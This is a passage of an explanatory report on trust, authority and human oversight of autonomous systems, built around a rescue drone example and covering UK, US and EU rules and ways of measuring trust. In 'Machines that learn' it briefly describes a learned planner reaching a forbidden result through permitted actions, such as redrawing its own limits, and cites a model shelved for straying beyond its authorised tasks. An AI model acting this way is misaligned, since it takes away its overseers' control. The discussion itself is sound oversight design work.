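References deserve the same suspicion. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which people tended to trust answers that contained references, even invented or irrelevant ones, but typically trusted the answers less once they looked the references up. A link to the heat image is worth putting on the coordinator's screen only if she will sometimes open it.

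### Trust without transparency

If explanations are so unreliable, a leader may not need them. Wood (2026), writing mainly about military AI in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust does not require transparency. By transparency he means being able to follow how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs.

His first premise is that people are opaque. We trust colleagues even though we can't see into their minds. Dogs are opaque too, and soldiers trust combat dogs that can act on their own and even disobey. Wood adds that testing can show that an opaque machine is capable and reliable. If it holds back whenever a target is unclear, we might even call it ethical. People who know a machine well can also sense when something is about to go wrong, as a pilot does with an aircraft.

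Wood concludes that the people in charge of such machines should see themselves as "handlers" rather than users. A dog handler works with the dog throughout its training and decides when to let it off the leash. An AI's handler should likewise take part in its training, try to trick or break it, decide when it is safe to use, and help investigate its mistakes. The handler is also responsible for what the AI does.

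The premise about people is true of their brains, but people can explain their plans. A ground party's leader tells the coordinator by radio where she is going, why, and when she expects to arrive. If she reports the gully clear, the coordinator can ask whether she looked under the overhang. The comparison shows that trust doesn't require seeing the mechanism, but human teams still depend on the kind of information in all three levels of Chen and colleagues' model.

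A handler can also see when a dog is tired, frightened or following a scent, whereas a drone with a failing camera may look normal unless its display shows the fault. Wood adds that a fault in networked software can spread to many machines at once, and that an AI's mistakes come from causes such as bad data or electronic attack rather than fear. He also warns against carrying too much affection over from dogs to machines, citing a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

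Testing is a better foundation. Wood imagines a system that passes tests in "myriad conditions", but he accepts that new environments will always be difficult for AI. The coordinator therefore needs to know when the drone is in conditions it wasn't tested in. If it was never tested over snow, a message on her screen that snow has begun to fall in the gully may be more useful to her than years of good results in summer.

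Familiarity is the weakest premise, because it can increase trust without improving prediction. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners aren't always good at predicting their animals' behaviour. The coordinator also gets too little feedback from real searches to learn much from them. Taking part in the drone's trials, as Wood recommends, would help, because the organisers can tell her which reports were wrong.

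Accountability also requires records that someone can audit. After a failed search, the walker's family and the service will want to know what the drone recorded and what the coordinator saw. Wood says that opaque systems make it harder to assess a military operation afterwards, and that auditable processes could help handlers find hidden mistakes.

His central claim still holds in a narrower form despite these objections. A coordinator can have warranted trust in a drone whose detector nobody fully understands if she knows the drone's record and can tell whether tonight's conditions match those in which it built that record. She also needs to know where the drone is, what ground it has covered and what it is about to do.

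### Matching the display to the decision

During a search, the coordinator's screen should show information that could change what she does while she still has time to act. In the earlier case of a drone heading for a helicopter, she needs the drone's position, its next move and a way to stop it, but not an explanation of its behaviour.

High stakes justify showing the leader more information, but only if she can use it. If the machine reports that the gully is "clear", it would help her to see the error rate in the current weather and a map of the ground the camera couldn't see, so that she can send a party there. A written argument that the gully is empty would take longer to read and might make her accept a wrong report.

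The display should present evidence according to how well the leader can check it. When the software flags a possible person, she can open the heat image and judge the shape herself. The image is less useful for a "clear" report, because a walker under an overhang won't appear in it. If she has no way to check a report, the display should show the trial record and keep the sector marked as unsearched whenever the risk is above the service's limit.

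| Decision | Time | Stakes | Can she check? | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the drone near a helicopter | Seconds | High | No | Position, next move, predicted conflict and a stop control |
| Follow up a possible person | Minutes | High | Yes, from the image | Heat image and location |
| Accept "clear" with a party free | Minutes | High | Yes, on foot | Error rate in these conditions and gaps in coverage |
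| Accept "clear" with no party free | Minutes | High | No | The same, with the sector still listed as unsearched if the risk is above the limit |
| Choose between two similar slopes | Minutes | Low | Not worth the effort | The plan on the map, with reasons on request |
| Decide whether to use the drone tonight | An hour or more | High | Yes, against trial records | General limits, recent updates and what the planning software tries to achieve |

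The last row includes the planning software's aim because a machine can give a correct answer to the wrong question. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker in fog who asks an AI which path to take. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. Waiting or turning back might have been wiser. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust works for well-defined choices but not when the goals and options are unclear. They note that researchers have still applied trust calibration to personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions, and cite Ojewale and colleagues' 2026 study of visual uncertainty cues in advice from language models.

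The coordinator makes both kinds of decision. Accepting or rejecting a "clear" report is a well-defined choice, and an error rate helps her make it. Whether to keep searching in a storm depends on the risk to her own parties, which the drone's software may not consider. If the software plans routes to cover the most ground per battery, the display should show this, because she may prefer to search the most dangerous ground first.

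The service can use the forecasting test described earlier to try out a new item on the display. Two groups of coordinators work through the same cases, one with the item on the screen and one without it, and the service compares their forecasts and the time they took. The service should remove an item that slows coordinators down without improving their forecasts, even if they say they like it.

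## Setting authority and responsibility

Suppose the drone leaves the ridge to follow a heat signal that turns out to come from a sheep, and the walker was lying on the part of the ridge the drone never searched. The walker's family will ask who decided that the drone should leave. The coordinator may not have known it had left, and the maker may reply that the software worked as designed.

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* requires that an enquiry be able to trace every decision and action of the team to an identifiable person or role-holder, in the organisation that uses the system or the one that supplies it. Gillespie bases this requirement on lawyers' views, including those in a 2022 report on automated vehicles by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The commissions concluded that levels of vehicle autonomy have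 no legal meaning. If the vehicle drives itself, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible. Otherwise, the driver is responsible.

Gillespie asks three questions. Can designers build a team that reassigns its own tasks and still assign liability for every action to an identifiable person or organisation? What guidance would make this clear to everyone involved, including regulators? And how do the people who may be liable come to trust the system enough to do their work?

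### A hierarchy of limited powers

Gillespie answers the first two questions with a strict hierarchy. It adapts 4D/RCS, a military command architecture that extends from headquarters down to the moving parts of a single vehicle. Each unit, or "node", can be a person, a machine or a mixture, and reports to only one node in the level above.

| Level | Role | In the mountain search | A typical decision |
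|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Team leader | Sets goals and priorities, resolves conflicts | The coordinator | Whether to give up the ridge for the gully |
| 2. Interface | Turns her instructions into goals, shows her unsolved problems, monitors her workload | Her screen and the software behind it | Which problem to show her first |
| 3. Task manager | Divides resources among tasks | The software that assigns sectors | Whether to swap the order of two sectors |
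| 4. Individual tasks | Plans and runs one task | The software running "search the ridge", or a ground party's leader | Where to make the next pass |
| 5. Resources | Do the work | The drone's camera, motors and battery | How to hold height in a gust |

Each node has four main parts. The sensing part interprets data. The world model represents the current situation and predicts the results of each possible action. The value judgement part ranks those actions by how well they meet the node's goals. The behaviour generator then issues the chosen action, usually as instructions to the nodes below.

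Before releasing an action, the behaviour generator checks it against the node's authorised power, which is the range of actions the node may take without referring to its superior. Every other action is forbidden. Because the limit is a list of permissions, designers don't have to foresee everything that could go wrong. If the node may not take the highest-ranked action, it tries the next. If it may take none of them, it puts its part of the system into a fail-safe state and informs its superior. The superior reconsiders its own options and, if it has none, passes the problem up, if necessary as far as the leader.

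Information can go straight up to any level, so the coordinator can check the drone's battery at any time. Orders go down one level at a time because, if she could command the motors directly, the task manager might keep planning with an outdated position for the drone.

### Following a heat signal

The drone is halfway along the ridge when its camera picks up a faint heat signal just outside its sector. A level 5 node interprets the image and passes it to the node running the ridge search. That node's world model predicts that if the drone follows the signal, it may find the walker but won't finish the ridge before dark. If it carries on, it will finish the ridge, but the signal may be gone by the time anyone looks. The value judgement ranks following the signal first. But the node is authorised to fly the drone only within the ridge sector, so its behaviour generator can't release that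 action.

The scheme has a gap because, in the process that Gillespie describes, a node that can't take its first choice moves to the next and informs its superior only when no choices remain. The drone is allowed to continue along the ridge, so it does, and nobody has to decide what to do about the signal. Elsewhere, the paper proposes triggers that could close this gap by referring certain critical decisions to the leader before the system acts. The rescue service would need a trigger that makes the drone refer the choice whenever it sees a possible person but has no authority to make its preferred response.

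That trigger sends the question to the task manager at level 3. The task manager may swap sectors but may not leave one unfinished at dusk, so the question goes on to the coordinator. The drone keeps searching the ridge until she answers. Her screen shows the heat image, the nearest ground party and the area each option would leave unsearched. She tells the drone to follow the signal. Her order goes back down the same chain and widens the ridge node's limits for this flight only.

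If cloud covers the ridge while the drone is waiting, the drone may have no permitted way to continue and will need its fail-safe. Flying home would protect the drone but not the walker, so the fail-safe also has to put the rest of the ridge back on the list of unsearched ground and alert the coordinator, as the reliance claim requires.

If the signal turns out to be a sheep, an enquiry can use the record to work out who was responsible for what. The coordinator answers for choosing the signal rather than the ridge, given what her screen showed, and the maker answers for the detector. Whoever wrote the limits answers for which choices she was given, and Gillespie accepts that the scheme puts a heavy burden on that person. None of them is necessarily at fault, because a sensible choice can turn out badly.

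### Writing "reasonable" as a limit

The check on authorised power is in effect a test of whether an action's consequences are reasonable. Gillespie points out that "reasonable" is a social and legal term, not an engineering one. At the lower levels, engineers can usually replace it with a technical limit, such as the edge of a sector. At the higher levels, they would need something like "do not abandon a sector without good reason", which depends on how strong the signal is, how late it is and who else is nearby. An AI could weigh these factors, but then the safeguard might behave unpredictably. Gillespie wants lawyers, social scientists and engineers to turn such terms into fixed limits over several rounds of work.

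Fixed limits will still sometimes be wrong. A drone that is never allowed to leave its sector will miss some people it could have found, while one that is allowed to follow any heat signal will waste search time on sheep. Referring doubtful cases to the coordinator helps, but it takes up her time. She will also have to judge some actions that she didn't expect but may still find reasonable.

The check also relies on the world model's predictions, so if the map is wrong, the drone may predict that a dangerous flight will be harmless and pass the check. Limits on things the drone measures directly, such as height and battery level, depend less on the world model being right.

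The service needs to limit the drone's messages as well as its movement, because a message can do the most harm. A "clear" report on the gully, for example, may end the search there. Gillespie would apply authorised power to a machine's "cyber" outputs as well as its physical ones. The service could therefore let the drone report that it saw nobody, but let it mark a sector as searched only in conditions the service has approved it for.

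### Too many referrals

A leader who gets too many needless referrals will stop paying attention to them. Gillespie says the false alarm rate must be low for the leader to keep trusting the system, but admits that deciding when to refer will be hard because the data are mostly uncertain.

When the stakes are high, though, most worthwhile referrals will look like false alarms. Under the earlier checking rule, a "clear" report can be worth checking even if it is 98% likely to be right. Based on the trial figures, even in fog, 85 of every 100 referred reports would be correct. A coordinator who judged the drone by how often its referrals uncovered an error would wrongly conclude that it was wasting her time.

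Standing rules can remove many of these referrals. If the drone has no authority to mark a sector as searched when there is fog, the sector stays on the list, and the coordinator doesn't need a separate message about each report. She can focus on choices that no rule settles, such as what to do about the heat signal.

Gillespie also wants the interface to monitor the leader's workload through signs such as slow responses, and to offer her ways to reduce it. But the leader can hardly answer for problems the interface doesn't show her. Gillespie requires an adaptive interface to still show the leader everything she needs to accept responsibility. When she is overloaded, that may be more than she can read, and the service then has to give her less to do or appoint a second person.

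Small teams have this problem most often, because the leader may also be running one of the tasks. A coordinator who is talking a ground party down a cliff can't also make decisions about heat signals. Gillespie suggests either setting up a temporary substitute chain of command or postponing the lower-level task and letting the system manage the consequences. In a mountain search, a named deputy is safer, because guiding the party down can't be postponed and the heat signal may not last.

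### Decisions too fast for a person

The leader can't examine every decision before the machine acts, and some decisions are too urgent to refer to the leader. For example, if a helicopter comes round the ridge, the drone has to move out of its way at once.

In such cases people have to make their decision earlier. The service sets a rule beforehand that allows the drone to leave its sector to avoid an aircraft and specifies which way it should go. The coordinator decides whether to fly it while a helicopter is in the area. An enquiry can trace the manoeuvre to the people who made these two decisions, even though nobody approved it at the time. Holding them responsible is fair only if they knew roughly how the drone would behave, so such a rule needs more testing than one that leaves time for a person to step in.

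### Machines that learn

Learned software may respond differently to situations that look alike to its leader, and it may change as it learns. Gillespie would allow it in the sensing, the world model and, with more caution, the value judgement, but not in the behaviour generator. A learned planner could propose following the heat signal, but a fixed check would determine whether the drone may do so. Engineers could use AI to develop tools for that check, provided they test the tools thoroughly and make sure the tools don't change after installation.

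This makes it easier to limit a learned component's actions, but not its mistakes. If the detector learns to ignore people in pale clothing, it may wrongly report "clear" without exceeding its authority. A learned planner may also find a permitted way to reach a forbidden result. For example, if it is forbidden to leave its sector but allowed to redraw sector boundaries, the sector limit does not constrain it. Only a node's superior should be able to change the node's limits, which is also Gillespie's rule.

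Functions are harder to separate in AI agents built on language models, because a single model often interprets the situation, ranks the options and issues the command. Engineers can still put a separate program between the model and its tools to block any command that isn't on a fixed list. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model after safety tests. The reported problems included trouble staying within authorised tasks. A separate check doesn't rely on the model to stay within its limits, but the model can still do harm through a series of commands that are each on the list.

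### Learning to trust the hierarchy

Gillespie's answer to the third question is that the people who may be liable can see which options the lower nodes evaluated, and know that no node can exceed its authority. If the coordinator distrusts how the drone follows heat signals, she can narrow that node's authorised power so that it has to request her approval first, and widen it again if its requests are consistently sensible.

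This is a practical way to let someone rely on a machine gradually, though it increases referrals just when that person is least sure of the machine. Gillespie argues for the design by working through several imagined teams, including a care robot and a planetary rover, but doesn't measure whether leaders trust a system built this way, or whether they trust it only where they should.

### Directability

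A service could meet the traceability requirement by recording the coordinator's name beside everything the drone does. Investigators could then identify her at once, even if she had no means of stopping the drone. She also needs directability, the ability to change what the machine is doing in time to affect the outcome.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a broader definition, taken from Johnson and Bradshaw, in which team members can influence one another. The coordinator can send the drone to the gully, and the drone can prompt her to move a ground party out of a storm's path.

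The report recommends studying directability alongside transparency and explanation, because people in different parts of an organisation may need different things from "transparency" and because explanations are sometimes impossible, as in teams of people and animals. It also notes that people may distrust a machine that performs well, because it acts on information they don't have and seems to be pursuing a different goal. An explanation can reveal such a conflict but can't settle it. If the coordinator learns that the drone is covering as much ground as it can per battery, she still needs a way to make it search the dangerous ground first.

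These are the committee's judgements about what researchers should study, not experimental results. The robotics contest described earlier offers some support, because the winning team did better once its operator could interrupt the robot's scripts.

For the drone to be directable, the coordinator needs to be able to stop it, send it elsewhere, and change its priorities and limits. She doesn't have to approve every step and can leave the steering to the software. The National Academies committee notes that even a machine that follows set "plays", as a sports team does, needs some authority of its own if it is to save anyone work.

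### What a real override needs

A stop button gives the coordinator authority on paper. To use it well, she needs information, time, skill and permission.

The information she receives has to show her a problem while she can still correct it. If her map shows only completed sectors, she won't learn that the drone has left the ridge until the ridge fails to turn green.

The time available has to cover everything between the first sign of trouble and the machine's response:

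time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to send the command + time for the machine to respond < time until harm

If a drone's operator needs more time to notice a hazard, understand it and respond than she has before it causes harm, she can't prevent the harm, even if her job description makes her responsible for doing so. The service using the drone can make it warn her sooner or fly more slowly, or give the software authority to respond safely by itself. A faster stop button won't help much if she needs most of the time to understand what is happening.

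Skill matters because stopping the machine is useful only if what happens next is better than letting it continue. A coordinator who never flies the drone by hand shouldn't have to take the controls when its software fails in a gale. She can more safely order a manoeuvre that the service has planned and tested, much as the Air Force pilot described earlier put his aircraft on a pre-planned heading.

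An operator who is formally allowed to override a drone must also be free to do so in practice. If managers demand a written justification whenever she overrides it, but never when she accepts its advice, she has a reason to accept bad advice. Draft guidance from the European Commission makes a similar distinction for recruitment software, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). It considers how much influence a system actually has on a decision, so having a human formally make the final decision doesn't necessarily keep the system out of the high-risk category.

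Only one person at a time should have permission to direct the machine. In Gillespie's example of a planetary rover, controllers on Earth direct the rover until astronauts arrive, and a protocol then stops the controllers from sending instructions while an astronaut is in charge. The service needs a similar rule for the drone if a ground party also has a controller, and another for when one coordinator goes off shift.

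The leader may also lack authority over some decisions. In Gillespie's example, a care robot looks after an elderly person, who is its team leader and has the right to refuse medicine. The robot may offer the medicine again five minutes later but may not force the person to take it. After several refusals, it alerts someone outside the team because the situation requires medical judgement.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

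The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* follows the Law Commissions in treating a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A vehicle therefore doesn't count as driving itself if a person has to watch the road and be ready to step in.

Every authorised vehicle must have a "self-driving entity", an organisation with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Some vehicles will also carry a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take control but isn't driving. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives itself. The protection has exceptions. For example, a user who engages the system when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state commits an offence.

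The rules on handover cover several of the conditions for a real override. The vehicle can issue a "transition demand", which requires the user to take control within a set period. The government must set requirements so that, as far as reasonably practicable:

- any lawful user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over
- the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
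- it gives another signal when the period ends
- it deals safely with a user who doesn't respond.

Once the period has ended, the user can be liable again, unless the offence results from the vehicle's failure to meet the last requirement. The Act also protects a user who takes over in time if the vehicle's earlier driving leads to an offence after the handover, as long as the user drove as well as a careful and competent driver could reasonably be expected to. A driver who claims the protection has to prove that he or she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the period hadn't run out. Records of who was in control, and when, will therefore matter a great deal.

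If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of a lorry that stops at night, with nobody in the cab, because it has met a problem it can't resolve. The operator needs people and procedures ready to decide what happens next. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

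Most of this was not yet in force in late 2026. The rules on passenger permits took effect in May 2026, but the liability rules had not. The government could not authorise any vehicle until Parliament approved a statement of safety principles, which Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, expected to lay before Parliament in 2027. No driver in Britain therefore had the new protection. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaves the question of how safe a handover must be to the wider framework rather than the principles. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK expected a further consultation on that framework around the turn of the year.

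### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns responsibility along a chain of command. Designers must make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises or directs the use of a weapon, or operates one, must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

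"Appropriate" raises the same difficulty as "reasonable". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 directive without clarifying it. The phrase can apply to weapons as different as a guided missile and a ship's air defences, but it gives an enquiry little basis for judging a commander's conduct.

Other, more specific parts of the directive require the interface to make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. This is much like authorised power with a referral and a fail-safe.

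Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review if the earlier approval doesn't cover it. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle alone. These weapons still need approval through the department's other procedures, but they skip this review, even though operators have the least time to correct them. The exemption is defensible because these weapons are allowed to attack only objects, such as incoming missiles, and crew members could die if the defence were slower.

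The 2023 version of the directive appears to still be in force. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists it among current policies. The directive doesn't cover unarmed craft, so it wouldn't apply to a search drone even if the US military flew it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The supplier (the "provider") either builds these measures into the system or identifies them for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to carry out.

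Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure they have competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover information, skill and permission well, but they don't specify how much time an overseer must have, although Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Article 14 also doesn't establish who must compensate a victim if oversight fails.

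These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gave the same dates in December 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, and that a separate rule covers systems that public authorities use.

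### Dividing responsibility for the drone

| | UK Act | US directive | EU Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the machine | The self-driving entity, and a licensed operator if nobody aboard can take over | Officials who approve it, commanders and operators who use it | The provider for its design, the deployer for its overseers |
| What the person in charge must be able to do | Take control after a demand | Exercise "appropriate" judgement and deactivate functions | Understand, disregard, override and stop |
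| When a person isn't expected to intervene | While the car drives itself, until a demand runs out | Depends on the weapon | Not specified |
| Status in December 2026 | Liability rules not in force, implementation planned for 2027 | In force | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Only the UK Act protects the person in charge from blame for what the machine does. It can do so because someone else has accepted responsibility for the driving and the law specifies when that responsibility passes back. The American and European rules call for human judgement or oversight but do not specify such a moment. This approach suits tasks in which people and machines share decisions throughout, but it also makes it easier to blame the last person who could have intervened.

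A rescue service can combine the three approaches in its own rules. The maker is responsible for the detector within the conditions it was tested in. The service is responsible for the limits on the drone, for training and staffing, and for reapproving the drone after a substantial software change. The coordinator is responsible for the decisions passed to her with enough information and time to make them.

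The service also has to decide what happens if she doesn't reply. When the drone refers the heat signal to her, it should show how long she has to decide and what it will do after that. If she is busy on the radio and the time runs out, the drone carries on along the ridge, the signal goes onto the list for a ground party, and the log records that nobody chose. The service is responsible for that outcome because it wrote the rule and decided how many people would be on duty to answer.

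## Measuring the leader's trust and reliance

Even with a good display and clear authority, a coordinator may accept wrong reports from the drone or waste ground parties' time rechecking correct ones. Her employers need to know which she tends to do. They can see what she does, but they have to infer her trust, because it is an attitude.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the methods for measuring trust into self-report (asking people about their trust), behavioural (watching what they do) and physiological (recording signals from their bodies). These methods often give different results, partly because they measure different things.

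### Questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate how far they agree with seven statements that express trust in a system, for example that it is dependable, and five that express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. People who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other, so Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

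Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A model with one dimension fitted the answers poorly, and only a model that separated trust from distrust fitted acceptably.

A single score can hide the difference between someone who has no strong opinion and someone who feels both strong trust and strong distrust. On a scale from 1 to 7, a person who chooses 4 for every statement gets an overall score of 4.0, and so does a person who averages 5.4 on the trust items and 6 on the distrust items.

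The wording can also bias the answers. "Deceptive" fits a lying person better than a camera that misses things. A coordinator who thinks the drone is hopeless in fog may still deny that it is deceptive, and when the items are combined into a single score, her denial counts as trust. The five distrust items also come first, which may influence how people answer the rest. In more than half of publications, researchers reword the questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues warn that people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, so researchers should retest a reworded scale, but they rarely do.

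The same problem weakens the case for two dimensions. People often respond differently to positive and negative statements even when both concern the same thing, so some of the separation that Scharowski and colleagues found may come from the wording.

There are other reasons to measure distrust separately. The US National Academies committee cites studies in which highly reliable automation failed and people's trust then split into a high group and a low group. Differences in people's general readiness to trust did not explain the split well. The committee's working hypothesis is that people switch between looking for reasons to trust a teammate and actively suspecting it. A coordinator might think the drone excellent and also suspect that someone has hacked it. The service would learn of that suspicion only if it scored distrust separately. More practice with the drone would not ease it,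 but an engineer could check the radio link.

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman (2021) divide trust differently. According to Wood, they studied how ordinary people use words related to trust and found four groups, which they labelled reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up "performance trust" and the last two make up "moral trust". Wood gives the example of a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians. An army might rate it high for performance and low for ethics, and averaging the two ratings would not help anyone decide whether to use it. For a search drone, the performance items matter most, but low sincerity ratings might still be informative if they show that coordinators think the maker is hiding faults.

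Shorter scales exist for people with little time. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) names the Trust of Automated Systems Test as a popular one. Its nine statements cover how well the system performs and how well the user understands it. Some researchers ask only one question. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a review of 96 studies, found that researchers often justified single questions as less intrusive, but single questions are also less reliable. One question also can't show whether a coordinator doubts the drone's navigation or its detector.

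To answer any questionnaire, the leader has to stop work or rely on her memory afterwards. Her answers may also be a poor guide to what she does. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a study by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Their stated trust and their use of the chatbot differed so much that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". Other studies have found a strong relationship between stated trust and reliance. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the two generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely with workload, risk and the machine's performance.

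### Three layers of trust

The service also needs to know why a coordinator's score changes. Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task's difficulty, her workload and her confidence in doing the job herself. Learned trust comes from the particular machine's reputation and her own experience with it.

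Suppose the coordinator rates the drone higher in November than in June. If she saw it do well over the summer, the change is in learned trust and is probably warranted. But if she answered the November questionnaire during a busy night with too few ground parties, the change may be situational and may disappear by morning. To distinguish the two, the service has to ask about her general attitude once, before she first uses the drone, and later ask about the drone itself under similar conditions each time.

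### Following, overriding and checking

Behaviour is easier to record during work. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* lists measures such as how often people comply or agree with a machine, how long they take to decide, and how much they delegate to it. The service can log whether the coordinator acted on a report from the drone, overrode it or sent someone to check it.

Researchers often separate compliance, which means acting when a machine raises an alarm, from reliance in a narrower sense, which means not acting when it is silent. The coordinator complies when the drone flags a possible person and she sends a party, and she relies on its silence when it flags nothing and she sends nobody. Either can go wrong without the other. Complying too readily sends parties up to warm rocks, while relying too readily on silence may leave the walker in the gully all night. A single "follow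 rate" for flags and "clear" reports would combine errors that waste an hour with errors that miss a person. Elsewhere in this discussion, "reliance" covers both compliance and reliance in the narrower sense.

A log of what the coordinator did doesn't show why she did it. She may act on a report she distrusts, as in the earlier gully example. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may also rely on automation just to reduce their workload. The log should therefore show how many parties were free and what else the coordinator was handling at the time. Otherwise, an analyst may conclude that she trusted the drone when she was only short of people.

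### Gaze and brain signals

Physiological measures could provide a continuous record without interrupting anyone. Gaze has the clearest connection to trust, because people tend to watch a machine more closely if they doubt it. Stites and colleagues describe a study of automated parking in which people spent more time watching the system they said they trusted less. But looking longer doesn't always mean examining more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking research in which programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

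Heart rate is harder to interpret because it also rises with stress and workload. In a study of a self-driving golf cart, heart measurements, questionnaires and behaviour agreed little with one another. A coordinator's pulse during a search may reflect the demands of the search more than trust in the drone.

Stites and colleagues used scalp electrodes to look for a sign of trust in the brain's electrical activity. Participants watched a simulated algorithm identify the middle letter in rows such as HHSHH, in which the other letters can mislead. The algorithm was right either 60% or 90% of the time. One late brain response to its errors was larger when the algorithm was more reliable, plausibly because those errors were less expected. Two earlier responses did not vary with reliability, although De Visser and colleagues had previously found that one of them did.

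The link between brain responses and stated trust was also inconsistent. De Visser and colleagues found larger responses in people who reported more trust, but in one condition of the new experiment, more trust went with a smaller late response. Stites and colleagues accept that no brain response is specific to trust in automation. Their participants only watched the algorithm and never had to decide whether to use its answers, so the experiment measured reactions to errors, not reliance.

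Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, used a task closer to the mountain search. Seventeen people viewed a dim virtual landscape from a drone and decided whether objects on the ground were targets, while a coloured marker showed an AI's classification. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time if the marker appeared at once and 61.1% if it appeared about a second later. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, but the AI in the immediate condition was also less accurate overall (78% against 90%), so timing may not be the only cause.

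They then trained software to work out the right answer from people's brain signals. When the instant AI was wrong, this software was right 70.1% of the time, which suggests that the signals held information that people's answers did not. However, the software chose the part of each session and the range of response times in which the signals worked best, which can exaggerate accuracy. The method also needs a 32-electrode cap. For now, a rescue service will learn more from logging which heat images a coordinator opens.

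### Why the overall follow rate misleads

In a hypothetical example, two leaders each judge the same 100 hard heat images with advice from a machine that is right on 80 of them.

| | Leader A | Leader B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the machine when it is right (80 images) | 72 | 78 |
| Follows the machine when it is wrong (20 images) | 12 | 6 |
| Follows the machine in total | 84 | 84 |
| Under-reliance: rejects right advice | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% |
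| Over-reliance: accepts wrong advice | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |

Leader A makes both errors more often. She accepts most of the wrong advice and rejects four times as much right advice as leader B. A log that recorded only how often each leader followed the machine would not show this difference, because both follow it 84 times.

The service needs to know both how often a leader rejects right advice and how often she accepts wrong advice. Without any skill, she can reduce the first rate to zero by accepting all advice, or the second by rejecting all of it.

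Twenty wrong answers are too few to draw a firm conclusion about over-reliance. If the two leaders were equally likely to accept wrong advice, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

The table also can't show how much the machine influenced either leader. If leader A had already seen a person in the image when the machine flagged one, she agreed with the machine without needing to rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only cases where the human and the AI initially disagree, and defines the reliance level as the probability that the human then chooses the AI's answer. To calculate it, researchers must record the human's own answer before showing the AI's.

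### Following too often or at the wrong times

Guo and colleagues also separate two causes of bad decisions. A leader may follow the machine too often or too rarely, or she may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases.

The two leaders show roughly how this works. The machine gave only 80 right answers, so anyone who follows it 84 times must accept at least 4 wrong ones. Leader A made 20 mistakes about the advice, 12 by accepting it and 8 by rejecting it. Because she followed the machine 84 times, 4 of these were unavoidable. The other 16 came from failing to tell good advice from bad. Leader B made 8 mistakes, of which 4 were unavoidable and 4 came from the same failure.

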